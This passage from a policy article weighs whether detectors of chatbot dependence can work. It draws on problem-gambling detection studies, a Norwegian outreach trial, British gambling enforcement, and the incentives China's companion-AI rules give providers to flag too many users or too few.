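The table shows what a model with an area of 0.83 could achieve at three thresholds, assuming that the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width. The base rates are illustrative and do not come from the study.

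| Share of cases caught | Share of non-cases flagged | Flags that are right, base rate 1 in 10 | Flags that are right, base rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 37% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 32% | 22% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 63% | 14% | 0.15% |

Even where problem gambling is common, most flags would be wrong at all three thresholds. Murch and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between sensitivity and precision limits these models. Their model also detects problems that customers already had, which is easier than predicting new ones. The customers who agreed to take part may differ from those who refused.

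Auer and Griffiths (2023) found more specific signs of financial trouble in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling with account-based player data in an online casino setting*. Among 1,287 customers of a European online casino, those who reported gambling problems lost more money per session, made more deposits per session and emptied their accounts more often. Auer works for a company that sells software for tracking gamblers, so independent replication would be valuable.

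Some other models predict a different outcome, such as customers' decisions to ban themselves from a gambling site. *Using machine learning to predict self-exclusion status in online gamblers on the PlayNow.com platform in British Columbia* (Finkenwirth, MacDonald and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach. Self-exclusion is easy to count, but like the removals from home in Allegheny County, it is a proxy, and it misses people who have a serious problem and keep gambling.

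### Whether contacting gamblers helps

The best evidence that intervention works comes from a Norwegian trial that used no complicated model. In *Reaching out to big losers*, Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2019) selected customers from the top 0.5% by annual spending at Norway's state gambling company. They randomly assigned 1,003 customers to a phone call about their spending, 1,003 to a letter and 1,003 to neither.

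Over the next 12 weeks, the customers' theoretical losses, or the amounts they could expect to lose given their bets and the odds, fell by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the control group. A follow-up study found that the reductions lasted for a year.

This trial is much stronger evidence than anything available for chatbot reminders. It shows that a simple signal can be useful if the response helps. But the trial measured gambling with only one company, so it can't show whether people moved their betting elsewhere or had fewer problems in their lives. It also can't show whether a pop-up would work as well, and the different results for the phone call and the letter suggest that the form of contact matters.

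### Money lost and hours spent

A gambling operator's records capture part of the harm directly, because they show exactly how much each customer has lost on its site. A model that uses these records can still be wrong about whether a customer has lost control. A chatbot company's records show hours of use and the words exchanged, which are weaker evidence of harm because an hour with a chatbot may leave someone better off.

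The size of a loss still doesn't show how much harm it did, because a customer who loses £500 may have spent it on a night's entertainment or may now be unable to pay the rent. Britain tries to address this by requiring operators to check public records for signs of financial vulnerability, such as bankruptcy, when a customer's net deposits exceed £150 in 30 days. Chatbot companies have no comparable way to find out whether a user has stopped seeing friends.

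Gambling researchers also have a widely used questionnaire with established thresholds, while researchers still dispute the scales for chatbot dependence. Some signals do carry over, such as frequency of use, which was among the better predictors in Quebec and which chatbot companies can measure just as easily. But gambling models are only moderately accurate even with better records and a more settled reference standard, so a detector of chatbot dependence probably wouldn't do much better from usage logs alone. Conversations could partly compensate when users describe what is happening to them.

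### Incentives to flag too many users, or to stop looking

A provider that has a duty to detect dependence but no standard of accuracy to meet can be blamed mainly for the cases it misses. Regulators can examine the record and ask why nobody acted if a user dies after weeks of alarming messages, but probably nobody will complain if 100,000 users receive a needless pop-up. The easiest way to avoid blame is therefore to lower the threshold for flagging users. Under the model in the table, raising sensitivity from 50% to 95% would increase false flags from about 93,000 to about 626,000 for a service with a million users and 1,000 real cases.

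For pop-ups, the likely harm is that users learn to ignore them. The same incentive is more worrying when the response is to call a relative, although the Measures limit such calls to cases of clear danger.

British gambling regulation tends to penalise operators for missing signs of harm. In 2023 the Gambling Commission announced a £19.2 million settlement with businesses owned by William Hill, whose failures included letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. Wrongly flagging a customer is unlikely to cause such a scandal. Operators must, however, review automated decisions about strong indicators of harm and let customers contest them, which gives some protection against false alarms. The Chinese Measures require a specific appeal route for people a provider identifies as minors, but an adult wrongly flagged as dependent has only the general complaints channel.

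A provider could also respond by looking less carefully for dependence. The duty to send a reminder begins when the provider discovers dependence, so a poor detector means fewer reminders to send and fewer awkward records to explain. The general duty to identify risks limits this strategy, but regulators would struggle to prove that a detector is too weak when they have not defined what it should find.

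Closing the service avoids both kinds of error. This is a much easier choice for a company whose companion feature is a small part of a popular assistant than for a start-up that sells nothing else. The Chinese withdrawals fit this explanation but don't prove it. There is no public evidence yet that Chinese providers are flagging too many users.

### Why regulators acted before better evidence

Chinese officials argue that the industry is growing too fast for regulation to wait. In an official commentary on the draft rules, summarised by Geopolitechs, Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology pointed to lawsuits against Character.AI in the United States and Italy's penalties against Replika. He warned of leaks of intimate data, emotional dependence that leads people to withdraw from society, and harm to the safety of vulnerable users. The government also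 wants companion AI to expand, and presents the rules as a way to make that growth safe.

China was responding largely to cases abroad. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that it had not yet had similarly publicised cases at home, but it had long restricted minors' gaming and internet use. Regulators extended tools they already used, including time reminders and modes for minors, to chatbots.

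Acting early is easiest to defend where waiting could lead to deaths or where the rule does not depend on a detector. A company can let users leave a conversation without a validated measure of dependence, and a user who announces a suicide attempt needs help even if no one has studied the classifier. The argument for acting early is weaker when the aim is to find dependent users, because a poor detector may not help them. Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) quotes Xin Yanyan, a governance researcher at Fudan University, who thinks regulators will have to keep working out in practice how to balance users' autonomy with necessary protection.

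Companies hold the data and have little reason to publish their errors, so they might take a long time to produce the evidence voluntarily. Provincial regulators in China already review providers' safety assessments every year. They could require each assessment to include interviews with random samples of flagged and unflagged users who agree to take part.
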